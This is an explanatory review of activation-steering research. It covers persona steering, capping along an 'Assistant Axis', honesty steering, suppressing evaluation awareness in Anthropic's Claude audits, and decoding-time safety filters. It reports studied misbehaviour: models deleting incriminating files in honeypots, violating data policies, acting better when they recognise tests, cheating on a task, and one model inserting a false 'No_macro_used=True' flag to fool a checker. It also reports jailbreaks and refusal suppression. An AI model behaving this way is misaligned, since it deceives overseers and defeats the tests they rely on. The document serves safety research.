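Izawa and colleagues had clearer success by steering only a few attention heads, the small units in each layer that carry information between tokens. In both of their main models, three heads in a single layer contributed most to all six personas, so they added the vector only there. They compared how strong a persona each method could produce while keeping coherence at 80 or above. For the humorous persona in Qwen, the average score was 60.7 out of 100 when they steered the three heads and 17.8 when they steered the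 residual stream.

Steering the heads performed best in 20 of 24 comparisons across the two models. The exceptions included steering Llama towards harmful personas. Two larger models had such heads in several layers, so this kind of targeting may be harder in larger models.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Developers can also change a model's behavior by prompting it. Wu and colleagues compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the intended concept, how relevant it was to the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a reply that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall. The table shows overall scores, with the steering methods applied at layer 20 of each model.

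| Method | 2B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Steering vector trained on examples (ReFT-r1) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference-of-means vector | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |

LoRA trains a small set of added weights, and ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' own method. Prompting did best on both models, by a wide margin on the larger one. The vectors came from weaker contrasts than they might have, because GPT-4o mini wrote the examples that contained a concept and the model to be steered wrote those without it. The difference between the averages therefore also included the difference between the two models' styles. An automatic process labeled the autoencoder features and often missed broader meanings.

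Later work has closed part of the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled examples to select and label autoencoder features and came close to LoRA's score. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.867 for a trained "shift adapter" on the 2B model and 0.914 for LoRA. Both papers compare steering with LoRA, but prompting had beaten LoRA in the original test.

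*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) introduced PSR, a method that trains a vector to imitate the effect of a prompt and varies its strength from token to token. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested A-PSR, a version that steers at every layer. A-PSR beat prompting on AxBench's own score, but the result changed when they counted a wider range of side effects, including losses in knowledge, mathematics and safety. Across 23 methods and two Gemma-2 models, no steering method brought out a concept more strongly than prompting without causing more side effects overall.

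The next table shows part of their results for the 2B model, as changes from the unsteered model on scales from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference-of-means vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

A-PSR expressed the concept most strongly and kept the text fluent, but its replies strayed further from what the user had asked. Steering with the difference-of-means vector reduced fluency nearly as much as it strengthened the concept. Yang and colleagues had one model write both examples in each pair in response to the same instruction, so the mismatch in AxBench's examples can't be the main reason for the difference-of-means vector's weak results.

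Steering still lets a developer adjust the strength continuously and produce stronger effects than a prompt does. Weak steering sometimes improved unrelated scores, and reversing the vector removed or reversed those gains, which suggests that overlapping features can help as well as harm. Both benchmarks used small models from 2024 and mostly tested whether steering made a concept appear in the text, so their results are weaker evidence about steering a current large model's character or caution.

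Testing in only one language can also miss damage. When Yang and colleagues gave the 2B model prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the difference-of-means vector brought out the concept about as strongly as in English. But the loss of fluency with the vector rose from 0.26 to 0.58, while the loss with prompting stayed below 0.02.

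## Steering applied only past a threshold

A developer can measure where each activation lies along the steering direction and change only those past a threshold, instead of steering every token. The main evidence that steering can be both safe and coherent comes from this approach. In experiments published in 2026, it made models less harmful or more honest, and in most settings their text stayed coherent and their benchmark scores did not drop much.

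### Finding the Assistant Axis

Developers train chat models to play one character, a helpful assistant, but the models can slip into others during a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in the activations that tracks these slips. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and an oracle, they had another model write five system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 replies per character.

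The researchers discarded replies that did not play the part, then averaged the activations over the rest to get one vector per character. They also averaged the activations over replies in the model's default manner. The Assistant Axis is this default average minus the mean of the character vectors, so it points from the played characters toward the assistant.

In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant end of the axis while helping with code, but drifted away when users described emotional distress or pressed them about their own consciousness. The further a model had moved from the assistant end in one reply, the more often it complied with a harmful request in the next, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But this distance is only a rough guide to harm, because "angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the assistant and the demon complied more often.

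### Holding activations at a floor

Lu and colleagues' control, activation capping, applies this rule to each token:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 10, an activation at 12 stays there, because the smaller of 12 − 10 and 0 is 0. For an activation at 7, the smaller of 7 − 10 and 0 is −3, so the rule adds 3 units along the axis, which brings the activation up to 10 and leaves the rest of it unchanged.

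To set the floor, the researchers recorded positions for 912,000 replies, some in the default manner and some in character, and tried four percentiles. The 25th gave the best balance between safety and capability, and it falls close to the average for default replies. (The percentile presumably counts from the assistant end, since most of these replies were role-play and should lie below the default average.)

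Capping a single layer had little useful effect. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80.

Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, describes capping as a light intervention that leaves most behaviour unchanged. But the floor is so near the default average that some ordinary tokens will probably fall below it and change slightly.

### Fewer harmful replies at little cost

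The main test used 1,100 prompts that told a model to adopt a persona willing to help with something harmful. According to the paper, capping cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60% without reducing capability, but Anthropic's own summary gives a cut of roughly 50%. The lower figure seems safer, because the rates in *Assistants That Assist Consistently*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, fell by about half, from 83% to 41% for Qwen and from 65% to 33% for Llama.

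Capping hardly changed scores on four benchmarks of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Qwen's score on GSM8K rose from 81% to 83%, and Llama's on the emotional-intelligence test rose from 83.1 to 84.1. Gains this small mean little, because Lu and colleagues found that switching to different serving software lowered scores by 2% to 3%. They also chose the floor and layers by comparing results on these same tests, which probably inflates the final figures slightly. Even so, capping preserved capability far better than O'Brien and colleagues' method of clamping a refusal feature at a high value, which reduced the MMLU score by almost half. Capping, by contrast, only raises an activation to a value that is ordinary for the model.

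The researchers also replayed long conversations with capping switched on. In one, a simulated user came to believe that Qwen was waking up, and the uncapped model told the user, "You're touching the edges of something real." The capped model hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour. In another, uncapped Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while capped Llama identified the user's distress and suggested contact with other people. The researchers chose these few examples, and the user's messages were fixed in advance, so the simulated user could not react to the changed replies.

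### Constant steering and two selective rules

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, by Herbster and colleagues, compares steering every token with steering only some tokens, using Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. The models ran under a malicious system prompt to either hide a failure or be dismissive towards someone in distress, and steering was meant to restore honesty or compassion.

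For honesty, the researchers collected the model's own honest and dishonest replies to 50 scenarios and trained a simple classifier to separate their activations. The classifier supplies both a steering direction and a boundary, m, between the two groups. With ρ for a token's position along the direction and α for the strength, the three methods work as follows:

- **Constant steering** adds α times the gap between the honest and dishonest averages to every token.
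- **Steering to a target** moves any token with ρ below m to a fixed point, which is the honest average plus α standard deviations.
- **Steering to a mirror point** adds 2α(m − ρ) to any token with ρ below m. When α is 1, the token ends up as far above the boundary as it had been below it.

Suppose the honest average is 4, the dishonest average is −2, the boundary is 1, the standard deviation is 1 and α is 1. The table shows where three tokens would end up and, for comparison, where capping at a floor of 1 would put them.

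| Starting position | Constant | Target | Mirror | Capping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6.8 | 5 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only constant steering moves the token already on the honest side. The selective rules differ most for the token at 0.8, just short of the boundary. The mirror rule barely moves it, while the target rule moves it by 4.2.

The strengths used in practice were much higher. For honesty on Llama, α was 36 for the target rule and 4 for the other two. In the example, an α of 36 would put the target at 40, ten times the honest average. The standard deviation comes from whole replies, which vary less than single tokens, so 36 is less extreme than it seems. These two rules therefore change only some tokens but change those by a large amount, whereas capping never pushes an activation above its floor.

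### Honesty, compassion and coherence

A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, scored each reply from 0 to 100 for the intended trait and separately for coherence. Each cell gives the trait score, then the coherence score.

| Condition | Llama, honesty | Llama, compassion | Qwen, honesty | Qwen, compassion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system prompt | 93, 95 | 81, 94 | 94, 95 | 83, 95 |
| Malicious system prompt | 24, 94 | 25, 88 | 31, 94 | 20, 91 |
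| Malicious, constant steering | 75, 89 | 78, 87 | 80, 93 | 71, 95 |
| Malicious, target rule | 77, 87 | 75, 91 | 66, 92 | 77, 95 |
| Malicious, mirror rule | 62, 89 | 71, 95 | 54, 93 | 78, 95 |

Constant steering and the two selective rules all undid much of the damage. The selective rules were not clearly better, and on Qwen, constant steering restored more honesty than either of them.

The high coherence scores partly reflect how the settings were chosen. Herbster and colleagues tried many layers and strengths, discarded any setting that lowered coherence below 90% of its normal level, and kept the one with the best trait score among the rest. The results away from the best settings are more informative. Constant steering degraded sharply after small changes in layer or strength, while the selective rules kept working over a wider range.

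Selective steering had its clearest advantage in general ability. Unsteered Llama scored 82.2% on MMLU. The next table shows its score with each method at the chosen setting.

| Method | Steered towards honesty | Steered towards compassion |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | about 69 | about 75 |
| Target | 65.8 | 78.3 |
| Mirror | 78.9 | 82.1 |

The mirror rule lowered scores by at most about three points, but the target rule lowered them more than constant steering did when the trait was honesty. Ordinary exam questions produced activations close to the honesty boundary or below it, and the target rule moved all those below it to the distant target. On Qwen, the same rule lowered scores by less than one point. A threshold protects a model's abilities only if the activations for neutral text fall on the side that the rule leaves unchanged, and a developer has to check this for each model.

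The contrast was greatest on toxicity, a trait the researchers had not used in developing the methods. All three brought Llama's non-toxicity score from 20 up to between 79 and 85. But at the strength that constant steering needed, a judge preferred its answers to ordinary requests over the unsteered model's only 6% of the time. For the selective rules the figure stayed between 44% and 53%, where 50% would mean no loss. (The researchers measured toxicity and answer quality at slightly different layers.)

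### Repetition in long conversations

Damage from steering can build up over a conversation as well as within a single reply. Herbster and colleagues tested honesty in 20 five-turn conversations and compassion in 40 ten-turn conversations. The intended trait lasted throughout under every method. Repetition of sentences and shorter phrases from earlier turns was highest under constant steering and lowest under the mirror rule. In the honesty test, the mirror rule's repetition rate was close to that of an unsteered honest model.

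Constant steering also produced more repetition within individual replies. In the compassion conversations with Llama, the share of repeated four-token sequences rose from about 4% to about 18% by the ninth turn, and coherence declined. A reader would probably notice this, but a developer who tested only single replies would not, because constant steering scored 78 for compassion and 87 for coherence in those tests.

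Better steering vectors may also reduce repetition, without a threshold. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, steered Qwen3-8B at every token over 20 turns and counted replies that were both fluent and on the intended concept. With an ordinary difference-of-means vector, the share fell from 36% to 10% as the model got stuck in loops. The researchers' method removes from the vector any component along which other concepts vary more than the intended one. With the resulting vector, the share fell from 93% to 80%, compared with a fall from 91% to 71% for a system prompt asking for the same concept. The test covered just five concepts on one small model, but it suggests that some of the repetition blamed on constant steering comes from poor vectors.

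A floor can also protect coherence directly. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes one that pulls a steered activation back whenever the activation points too far from a direction associated with coherent English.

### A more honest model or more honest-sounding text

Steering towards honesty could make a model's replies sound frank without making it disclose the truth. The scenarios used by Herbster and colleagues partly test for this. In each one, the model has failed in a specific way, such as missing a security flaw during a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The judge sees the facts that the model should disclose and counts omitting them as dishonest, so a reply that sounds candid but leaves out the flaw should score badly. Scores from 60 to 75 mean partial disclosure, so the mirror rule's average of 62 on Llama falls well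 short of a full account.

But every scenario contains a failure, so a model that had become inclined to confess to anything would also score well. A fairer test would include models that had done nothing wrong. The facts also come from the system prompt, so the scores measure whether the model passes on what it was told, not whether it reports its own beliefs.

The malicious prompt is also a weak stand-in for misalignment. When the researchers steered only the reply tokens, not the prompt tokens, Llama's honesty fell from 77 to 42 under the target rule and from 75 to 38 under constant steering. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from weakening the instruction to lie as the model reads it. A model that had learned to lie in training would have no such instruction.

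Other tests of the same honesty direction come closer to that case. The MASK benchmark checks whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it has stated elsewhere. Llama's share of honest answers rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target rule and to 75.5% with the mirror rule. Qwen's rose from 63.2% to 78.4% and 76.0%. This is better evidence of honesty, because sounding frank does not improve the score of a model that contradicts itself. Constant steering did about as well, at 77.1% for Llama and 78.8% for Qwen, so the gains come from the direction rather than the threshold.

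AuditBench uses models fine-tuned to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it when asked. An AI agent then tries to identify the behaviour. The agent succeeded in 83% to 91% of cases when its tools included selective honesty steering, compared with 42% to 44% without steering and 35% to 39% with the benchmark's original steering tool. The agent has to name the right behaviour, so vague confessions from the model would not be enough. The success rate does not measure how many of the steered model's statements were true, and the agent could discard false leads in a way that an ordinary user could not.

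The researchers also steered the impostors in *Among Us*, a game in which hidden impostors have to deceive the other players. The other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the target rule and to 80% with the mirror rule. Herbster and colleagues attribute the increase to the impostors' honesty rather than weaker play, arguing that neither rule measurably harms capability. But the target rule lowered this model's MMLU score by 16 points, so the 80% is the more convincing figure.

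One result suggests that steering can make a model's answers more honest without fully realigning the model. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, which made 40.7% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned, up from none. Steering raised the fine-tuned model's MASK score to between 75% and 79%, well above the original model's score, but 21% to 24% of its answers were still misaligned.

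### Later tests of capping

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, reran the conversation in which Qwen 3 32B comes to present itself as conscious. Capping activations only on the tokens the model wrote was enough to keep its replies near the assistant end of the axis. To test what carries a persona from one turn to the next, they altered the activations stored from the model's earlier replies by about 15% along that axis, without changing the conversation's text. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, while the altered model always called itself a language model. They describe these experiments as preliminary.

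Drift also affects newer models, including in settings that looked safe in the original study. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from ten organisations and found drift in long coding sessions in more than one model family. A one-off intervention, which the paper calls an anchor, largely restored the intended manner, so continuous control of activations may not always be necessary. Capping is also not an established safeguard in products. Lu and colleagues list production use as an open challenge, and Anthropic's public version is a research demonstration.

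The floor may not suit languages other than English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) measured Qwen 3 32B's default replies in 31 languages against the floor that Lu and colleagues had set using English. Only the English average was above it. In the other 30 languages, capping would therefore change the model's activations even when it was behaving normally, and the change would tend to be largest in languages with the least text on the web.

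The steering direction transferred across languages better than the floor did. In nine languages, steering towards the assistant end of the axis reduced the share of replies giving clearly harmful help from 51% to 23%, and the English axis worked almost as well as each language's own. Yoo and colleagues did not test a capped model on ordinary questions, so how capping affects those answers is unknown. Until someone tests that, a developer capping a multilingual model would be wise to set a separate floor for each language.

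## Steering away a model's awareness of being tested

Researchers can also use steering to study a model, by suppressing something inside it and checking whether its behaviour changes. In safety tests, Anthropic suppresses a model's awareness of being tested, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. If the steered model misbehaves, steering may have revealed what the model would do unobserved, or it may have caused the misbehaviour.

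### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises that it is being tested. The term implies nothing about consciousness. Researchers call the awareness verbalised when the model mentions the test in its reply or written reasoning, and unverbalised when only its activations indicate it.

Many safety tests are easy to recognise because they are contrived. A honeypot, for example, gives the model an apparent chance to misbehave unnoticed, such as by deleting incriminating files just before an audit. A model might leave the files alone because it recognises the test, or because it would never delete them. Its reply looks much the same either way, so researchers try to remove the model's awareness of being tested and run the test again.

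### Claude Sonnet 4.5

An early version of this experiment appears in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the model. Anthropic had noticed that Sonnet 4.5 rarely misbehaved when it mentioned a test. To find out what training had changed, the company compared the model with older ones using a decoding-time control on the logits:

amplified logit = new + α × (new − old)

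If a token has a logit of 2 in the new model and 1 in the old one, an α of 1 raises it to 3. Text sampled this way exaggerates whatever sets the new model apart. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the old model, the amplified Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing more often and earlier in its replies than it normally did. It also became blunter, so the method exaggerated more than its awareness of being tested.

Anthropic chose 14 directions that might represent awareness of being tested. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of short prompts, for example one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real scenario. The researchers steered away from each direction at every token, as strongly as they could without badly garbling the text, and a classifier removed any garbled transcripts.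 As a control, they did the same with ten random features. The table shows the results on three sets of tests.

| Test | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Misbehaved, unsteered | Misbehaved, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

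On the honeypots, every direction significantly reduced mentions of testing. Some directions produced no misbehaviour, and most of the others produced it in 1% to 5% of cases. The random features reduced mentions by less and never led to misbehaviour. Even with steering, Sonnet 4.5 did no worse than its predecessor, Sonnet 4, which misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage prompts without steering. The sabotage result rests on one or a few transcripts out of 50.

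In one honeypot scenario, the model had been leaking a company's techniques to students and could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without the deletion being logged. Without steering, the model refused emphatically and didn't mention a test. When Anthropic suppressed the direction that contrasts "testing" with "conversation", the model worked through its routine tasks and then deleted the files, without reasoning about whether it should.

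Steering increased misbehaviour more in an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 than in the final model, in some cases to above Sonnet 4's rate on the honeypots. Anthropic infers that later training improved the model's behaviour partly through awareness of being tested and partly in ways that did not depend on that awareness.

Anthropic also steered the model during automated audits, in which another model invents a scenario and plays it out over many turns. Suppressing "fake or suspicious content" or the fiction-versus-reality direction increased several kinds of misbehaviour, and the strongest effects clearly exceeded those of random features. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue aims of its own. In one audit, the unsteered model refused to train a system on user data marked "do not use", but the steered model did it and wrote that it was violating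 the policy.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a more uniform design. The researchers built four directions from contrasting prompts and steered at every layer with a strength of one tenth of the model's typical activation size, which was roughly the highest strength possible before the output became degenerate. They also built the control directions from contrasting sentences, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". The controls differ from the four test directions only in subject, so they are a closer comparison than random features.

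Only one direction had much effect in the audits. Suppressing the contrast between an AI "undergoing testing" and one "having a conversation with a user" reduced mentions of testing and moderately increased misbehaviour. The steered model misbehaved more than the unsteered Opus 4.5 but less than the unsteered Sonnet 4.5. The increase came mainly from the model cooperating with users who wanted to misuse it and following harmful system prompts.

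Steering hardly changed the results of other tests. Rates of sabotage, blackmail, framing someone for a crime, sycophancy and willingness to deceive a user on instruction stayed near zero under every steering direction, even where mentions of testing fell sharply. To check whether the model had been hiding knowledge of biology, Anthropic suppressed its awareness of being tested and, separately, its refusals during two sets of laboratory questions. Accuracy did not change significantly.

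Anthropic repeated the audits on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, again with the train sentences as controls. The three new directions stood for recognising a test, for being monitored and for behaving differently when observed. Suppressing them reduced mentions of testing and moderately increased misbehaviour, which still remained below the unsteered Opus 4.6's level. Cooperation with misuse rose most. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. (The card first attributes the effect to all three directions, but later describes "the other" awareness directions as having modest or nonsignificant effects, so it is unclear how evenly they shared it.)

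### Awareness in newer models

Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations seemed to largely distinguish tests from real use, and that this awareness had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

Awareness of being tested has since become more common. In each audit of its recent models, Anthropic had an investigator examine the model's activations with interpretability tools, and a judge then scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the evidence links awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Of the transcripts, 32% scored 6 or more for Claude Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 (September 2026) and 43% for Mythos 5.2 (November 2026).

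These figures don't show how often a model misbehaves, or whether awareness of being tested made a choice better or worse. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this effect. That estimate matters because audits inform judgements about safety, such as the rating in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low.

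A cruder experiment, which changed the prompt without altering the model's activations, suggests that the effect can now be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task that offered a forbidden shortcut, with and without an opening line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's share only fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one deliberately obvious environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

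### Revealed or manufactured misbehaviour

The steering results have two possible explanations. The model may behave well in tests partly because it recognises them, so removing that recognition reveals behaviour that its ordinary output concealed. Or steering may push the activations into a combination that no real prompt would produce, in which case the misbehaviour is an artefact of the steering.

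The random directions rule out the simplest artefact, in which any sufficiently strong steering makes a model misbehave. This control is weaker for Sonnet 4.5 than the card suggests, because Anthropic matched the random features in size to the ten chosen features but not to the four directions from paired prompts, which varied in size. The Opus 4.6 controls are better in this respect.

Comparing an awareness vector with random directions cannot show that it represents only awareness. The vector might also encode ethical caution, just as a politeness vector can also encode response length. Steering away from awareness could then make the model misbehave by reducing its caution, even if awareness had no influence on its behavior.

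Anthropic acknowledges this possibility for Sonnet 4.5 but considers it less likely, because the paired prompts do not mention good or bad behaviour and the features do not appear to encode ethics. This argument is only partly convincing, because a model with less sense of "fake or suspicious content" might well become less suspicious of a harmful request, whether or not it came from a tester. The argument is weaker still for Mythos Preview, because the prompts behind one of its directions do describe behaviour, in this case an agent acting differently when observed.

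Anthropic similarly suggests that checking for a test may be part of how Opus 4.6 recognises misuse. The model would then make the same check in real use, and its good conduct in the audits would carry over. This fits the results, in which cooperation with misuse increased but blackmail and sabotage did not. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, said this should not be very difficult to test. One test would be whether the same direction is active when the model refuses genuine attempts at misuse. Anthropic looked for signs of test awareness in Mythos Preview's everyday coding work and found them in only seven of about 2,700 turns, but ordinary coding contains little that would prompt suspicion.

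Steering might also have damaged the model's reasoning. Anthropic raises this possibility about the deleted files, since a model that misbehaves without steering usually reasons about it first. The unchanged biology scores are evidence against serious damage in Opus 4.6, but the persona experiments with Qwen and Llama showed that steered models can keep their scores on knowledge tests while their longer replies become incoherent. The transcript about the user data is better evidence against damage in Sonnet 4.5, because the model names the rule it is breaking and so has not lost track of it.

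Evidence gathered without steering is more useful for choosing between the readings. Anthropic measured how active four of the awareness features were in 1,000 replies that the earlier Sonnet 4.5 snapshot gave to the honeypots. Among replies that never mentioned a test, the features predicted misalignment slightly better than chance. So the features have some connection with the model's conduct when it isn't steered, but they explain very little of it.

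Researchers have also edited a model's written reasoning. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed passages in which the model recognised a test, and decreased when they inserted such passages from other transcripts. Edited reasoning is artificial too, but the model processes it as ordinary text, so its activations probably stay closer to normal than they do under steering. Like peralice's extra line, these edits indicate that awareness of being tested improves conduct in some models.

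The most direct check would use a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently under evaluation. A researcher can suppress such a model's awareness during a test and see whether it then behaves as it was trained to in ordinary use. A match would show that the method can reveal hidden behaviour, but not that it works equally well on differences that nobody trained in deliberately.

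This evidence favours the first reading about the direction of the effect, that Sonnet 4.5 probably behaved somewhat better because it recognised tests. It doesn't show that the model would delete evidence 8% or 9% of the time in real use.

### Awareness missing from the text

Steered rates are also hard to interpret because awareness can survive the steering. Anthropic looked for it in Opus 4.6 by using an activation oracle, a tool that interprets activations in words, on 50 random tokens from each reply to the blackmail test. A reply counted as showing awareness if any of the 50 interpretations suggested a test. Steering nearly eliminated mentions of testing and substantially reduced unspoken awareness, but its rate remained fairly high.

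That counting rule probably overstates how much awareness remained. If the tool wrongly reported awareness on 2% of tokens, and its errors were independent, about 64% of replies with no awareness would still count as aware. Even so, the steered model's near-zero blackmail rate doesn't show how often it would blackmail when it believes the situation is real. The same problem affects the other steered tests, whose rates may be too low if some awareness survived or too high if the steering also removed caution.

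Other tools also suggest that a model's text can omit what its activations represent. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one module to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During the audit of Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly require the descriptions to be true.

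With a tool of this kind, Anthropic found signs of awareness of being tested in 7.6% of Mythos Preview's turns in the audits, and in most of these the model did not mention it in its text. In one audit, a simulated credit-union customer hinted at suicide. In its written reasoning, the model treated the customer as a person who might be in distress, and it gently offered crisis resources in its reply. In the descriptions of its activations, however, the exchange appeared as a safety test. A second detector also flagged this transcript, but the two methods agreed only weakly across all the audits, so single readings are uncertain.

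A reader would find no fault with that reply, and it may be what the model would have written to a real customer, but the text alone can't show whether it is. The same problem affects any control that a developer judges only by output. For example, if a developer banned phrases such as "this appears to be a test", the output would almost never mention being tested. The model could still recognise the test and act accordingly, and the developer would have lost the most visible sign of it.

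During training, Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a task. It used them anyway and put an unused variable, "No_macro_used=True", at the top of its script. A checker that relied on this variable would have passed the script. Descriptions of the model's activations referred to misleading an automated checker, but its written text never mentioned one. Anthropic did not test whether those activations caused the model to add the false variable.

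## Safety filters that roll back or stop an answer

A safety filter may find a problem partway through an answer. It can then adjust the token scores and let the model continue, delete the latest text and have the model try again, or stop the answer and report the stop. A reader will notice a stop, but adjusted scores and deleted text usually leave no trace in the finished answer.

### Mixing in the scores of a safer model

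Much of the early work on adjusting scores aimed to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) noticed that a jailbroken model still gives some probability to words that begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", even when "Sure" is by far the most likely opening. Their method raises the probability of those refusal words.

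They first made a safer copy of the model by fine-tuning it on its own refusals of 36 harmful requests. During generation, both models score the next token, and the software keeps only tokens that rank highly with both. It gives each of these a new score and rescales the scores to sum to one:

P = p + α(p′ − p)

Here p is the token's probability under the original model, p′ is its probability under the safer copy, and α, which was 3 in the main tests, sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the original model gives "Sure" 0.60 and "I" 0.20, while the safer copy gives them 0.45 and 0.40. The formula then gives "Sure" a score of 0.60 − 3 × 0.15 = 0.15 and "I" a score of 0.20 + 3 × 0.20 = 0.80. The reply will probably start with "I", as in "I cannot help with that", although the safer copy gave "Sure" a slightly higher probability. When α is above 1, the formula exaggerates the difference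 between the two models, much as Anthropic's amplified logits exaggerated what training had changed in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The software adjusts only the first two tokens, and the original model generates the rest. Adjusting every token would take longer and could make the model too cautious, and a model that has started to refuse usually continues to do so.

On Vicuna, an early open model, the success rates of six jailbreak attacks fell from 40–100% to at most 9%. Replies took 7% longer to generate, and the model's score on MT-Bench, a helpfulness test scored out of 10, fell from 6.70 to 6.63. Llama 2's replies took 3% longer, and its score fell from 6.38 to 6.07.

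The attack success rates may understate how often attacks succeeded, because the scoring counted any reply with a stock refusal phrase as safe. Xu and colleagues report that in 31 of 250 replies the model refused and then complied anyway, and this scoring would probably have counted those as safe. But most of the improvement seems real, because GPT-4's ratings of how harmful the replies were also fell sharply, in one case from 4.7 to 1.12 on a scale from 1 to 5.

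SafeDecoding interfered more with harmless requests in a later test. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) tested Llama 2 7B on XSTest prompts, which are harmless but touch on sensitive subjects. With SafeDecoding, false refusals rose from 20.0% to 28.4% when a language model judged the replies, and from 26.8% to 65.6% when software looked for refusal phrases. The gap between 28.4% and 65.6% suggests that many replies opened like a refusal and then answered the question. SafeDecoding could easily have this effect because it changes only the opening.

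According to *TrajGuard* (2026), which checks the model's own activations for signs of risk, most later methods kept a second, safety-trained scorer. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* uses a small model with 1.1 billion parameters as the safer scorer and gives it more weight when it disagrees with the large model. Its false refusal rate on XSTest was 20.8%, as classified by a language model. Generation was also 8% to 29% faster, because the small model drafts tokens for the large one to check.

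Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, point out that someone who controls decoding can also use it to suppress a model's refusals. In their defence, which doesn't adjust any scores, the model first drafts its most probable reply. If the draft opens like a refusal, the user receives it. Otherwise, the software discards it and generates a reply normally. The check left normal generation unchanged for at least 98.1% of requests the model would not have refused, and added about 2% to 4% to the typical delay.

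### How CARE rolls back

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, designed a filter that deletes text because they found adjusting every token too destructive. They tested contrastive decoding, which subtracts an uncensored model's logits from those of the model in use. At full strength on Qwen2.5-7B, it cut the share of harmful replies from 12.28% to 6.55%, but the quality score for replies that were already safe without it fell from 64.5 to almost zero.

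CARE intervenes only when a guard model, a separate classifier that judges the text as the model writes it, finds a problem. In the main test it worked as follows:

1. The software holds back the latest 40 tokens in a buffer and shows the reader only the text before them.
2. After every 20 new tokens, the guard model reads the request and the whole reply so far, including the hidden part, and labels the reply safe or unsafe.
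3. If the label is "unsafe", the software deletes the 40 hidden tokens and returns the model's internal state to the point before them.
4. The software shows the model the request and its earlier reply and asks for a brief self-criticism that starts "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". This self-criticism fills the empty buffer, and the model later continues from it.
5. The guard model checks the new text. If it is still unsafe, the software tries again, up to five times in all.

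A rollback can remove only text that is still in the buffer. With a 40-token buffer, if the guard model detects a harmful answer only after 100 tokens, the reader has already seen the first 60.

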